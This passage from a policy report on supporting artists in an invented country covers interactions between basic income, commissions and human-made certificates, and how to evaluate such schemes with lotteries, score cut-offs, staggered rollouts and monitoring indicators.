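These totals hold only if the measures don't affect one another, which is unlikely. An artist on a basic income who already works full time on art has no spare hours for a commission, so a commission changes what they make but not how much. If 30% of the commissioned work went to such artists, the commissions would add 210 years instead of 300, and each added year would cost about €85,700. The ministry could give priority to artists who don't have a basic income.

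Income tests can cause a similar problem. If the ministry cuts emergency income by a euro for every euro earned, a recipient gains nothing by accepting a commission. Compulsory payment for training data can also lead a stock library to raise the prices of its human-made pictures, which leaves fewer sales for a certificate to protect.

Other measures also work better together. For example, a ministry that commissions a picture can ask for dated sketches, and the artist can use the same sketches to get a certificate that the work is human-made. This makes it easier for honest artists to prove that they made their work, and a label can't work if that is too hard.

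Public grants may also attract private money. English arts managers interviewed for *Crowding In* (Prendergast and Runacres, 2025) consider this effect crucial to their finances, though grant recipients have an obvious reason to say so. ArtsJournal points out that a grant can signal to critics and other funders that an artist deserves attention. But the signal may concentrate money on the same few people and make it harder for newcomers to find any.

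The Dutch economist Hans Abbing has argued that subsidies attract more people to the arts, and therefore produce more poor artists. In the invented country, suppose 10,000 artists earn an average of €20,000 each from the market. An extra €20 million of basic income raises their average income to €22,000. If this attracts 1,000 newcomers and total market earnings stay the same, the average falls back to €20,000. The ministry would then have failed to raise artists' average income, though it may have succeeded if its aim was more art.

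### Lotteries and how many people they need

The invented country's basic income has 1,183 places. If 3,000 eligible artists apply, the ministry can choose the recipients by lottery and follow 1,000 of the others as a control group. Paying each of them €650 a year to answer surveys, as Ireland did, would cost €650,000 a year.

The size of the groups determines how small an effect the survey can find. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, it has to be at least

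2.8 × standard deviation × √(1/recipients + 1/controls)

In the New York survey, weekly hours spent on art had a standard deviation of about 19. With similar variation, an evaluation of the invented scheme could detect a difference of 2.3 hours a week, which is enough to distinguish the assumed 10 extra hours from the less favourable 6.

Results for particular groups of artists are much less certain. Ireland's 2,000 recipients included only 184 writers, according to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions. If the control group had half as many writers, the survey could reliably detect only differences of about 7 hours a week or more. A ministry that wants to know whether support helps writers would need to plan a larger sample of them from the start.

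It should also survey both groups before payments begin. In New York, the researchers surveyed the control group only once, near the end of the scheme, and 23% of it responded, compared with 56% of recipients. If artists who had given up creative work were less likely to respond, the control group would look busier than it was and the payments would seem less effective. Sanders and Piggott warn that a permanent scheme may attract different applicants and have a different effect, so a good result from a pilot needs to be checked again in later rounds.

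### Score cut-offs and staggered starts

Few funders will choose everyone by lottery, but those that score proposals can still estimate what their grants achieve. If assessors score proposals out of 100 and the ministry funds those with at least 70, it can compare applicants who scored 70 or 71 with those who scored 68 or 69. The two groups should be nearly alike except that one received money. If the funded group averages 30 hours a week on art a year later and the other averages 24, the grant has probably added about 6 hours a week for artists near the cut-off. It may add much less for an artist who scored 95 and would have found the money elsewhere.

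*Making Subsidies Work* (Cingano, Palomba and colleagues, 2025) used such a cut-off to estimate how many jobs a large programme of subsidies to Italian firms created and at what cost. An arts funder could calculate its cost per additional year in the same way. But the Culture Recovery Fund's assessors gave pass or fail marks instead of scores, so Ipsos couldn't use this method. Keeping the numerical scores would cost a funder almost nothing. The assessors shouldn't know where the cut-off will fall, or they may push their favourites over it.

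Funders usually have plenty of unsuccessful applicants to compare with the successful ones. *Artist grants awarded to 303 artists* reports that Taike, Finland's arts promotion centre, funded 8% of 3,766 applications. A funder in that position could let assessors remove the weak proposals and then draw lots among those they can't confidently rank.

Small programmes are harder to evaluate. England's Creative Foundations Fund is spending up to £85 million on repairs and equipment for arts venues. It chose 74 of 119 full applicants, without a clear cut-off score. In *DCMS Creative Foundations Fund*, Lawton, McSwiney and colleagues (2026) calculated that most outcomes, such as visitor numbers, would have to nearly double before a comparison with unsuccessful applicants could detect the change. They suggest comparing early recipients with later ones if the government funds further rounds.

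In a staggered introduction, people or places still waiting serve as the control group. Italy's culture voucher worked somewhat like this, because the government introduced it for 18-year-olds in 2016 and each birth year became eligible in turn. Baldin et al. evaluated it with difference-in-differences, using household surveys from 2013 to 2019. The voucher increased cinema visits, reading and attendance at non-classical concerts, mainly among young people from poorer backgrounds, and it only partly replaced private spending. Cinema-going stayed higher after the money ran out.

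The invented country could introduce certificates in a few regions each year, in random order, and compare sales. This would work for local portrait painters but not for novelists, whose readers are spread across all regions.

### What to record before the money starts

The ministry should start recording artists' hours and their income from each source at least a year before the first payment. It also needs to decide who counts as an artist, since Woronkowicz, Noonan and Malone found that official statistics can miss artists without steady jobs. If the ministry broadened its definition halfway through and its count rose from 10,000 to 12,000, it might wrongly credit the payments for the increase.

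New entrants are people who register their first work or are first paid for one. Audience figures should be broken down by art form, because a total can hide who benefits. In France, *What Do Culture Vouchers Really Buy?* found that a €300 voucher for 18-year-olds increased cinema-going and comic reading but not visits to museums, theatres or the opera. Prizes and other grants are poor indicators of success, as ArtsJournal notes, because their number is fixed, so one artist's gain is another's loss.

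A simple measure of variety is the effective number of genres:

1 ÷ (sum of each genre's squared share of new works)

The ministry can track variety using the effective number of genres, which is one divided by the sum of the squared genre shares. Three genres with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% give about 2.6. If one grows to 80% and the others shrink to 10% each, the effective number drops to 1.5, even if artists are making more works than before. This number doesn't show whether novels within a genre are becoming more alike, so the ministry should also ask readers to compare samples.

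Records need to continue after support ends, because lasting effects can change the ranking of measures. Brounstein (2023), in *Public investment in the arts and cultural agglomeration*, found that the American government's arts employment programmes of the 1930s greatly increased the number of writers and some other artists in the cities they reached, and that these increases have lasted to the present day. In the invented country, three years of basic income cost €50,700 and add 0.75 of a year of work. If the support also leads the artist to do another 0.25 of a year of work after it ends, the cost per additional year falls from €67,600 to €50,700, below that of commissions.

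### Warning signs and what to change

| Warning sign | Likely reason | What to alter |
|---|---|---|
| Payments rise while new entrants fall | Money follows old catalogues, or beginners can't find a first job | Reserve places for newcomers and fund apprenticeships |
| Funds go mainly to established names | Assessors reward past grants | Limit repeat awards and draw lots among close applicants |
| Labels spread but sales don't change | Buyers don't notice the label, or don't care | Test a more visible label, then stop paying for it if sales still don't move |
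| Artists work more hours but audiences don't grow | Nobody is paying to show the work | Move money to exhibitions, tours and publication |
| Recipients' fees fall | Clients are taking advantage of the support | Set minimum fees for publicly funded clients and stop publishing recipients' names |

The ministry should decide in advance how bad a figure must get before it acts, because the people running a scheme can otherwise keep finding reasons to wait another year. For example, it could review the rules if first-time recipients get less than a fifth of the money two years in a row.

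Blaming the scheme for a fall in new entrants also requires a comparison with similar regions that are still waiting for support. Suppose new entrants fall by 20%, from 400 to 320 a year, in the regions that received support. If they fall by 35% in the regions still waiting, the scheme is probably helping, and cutting it would make the shortage worse.
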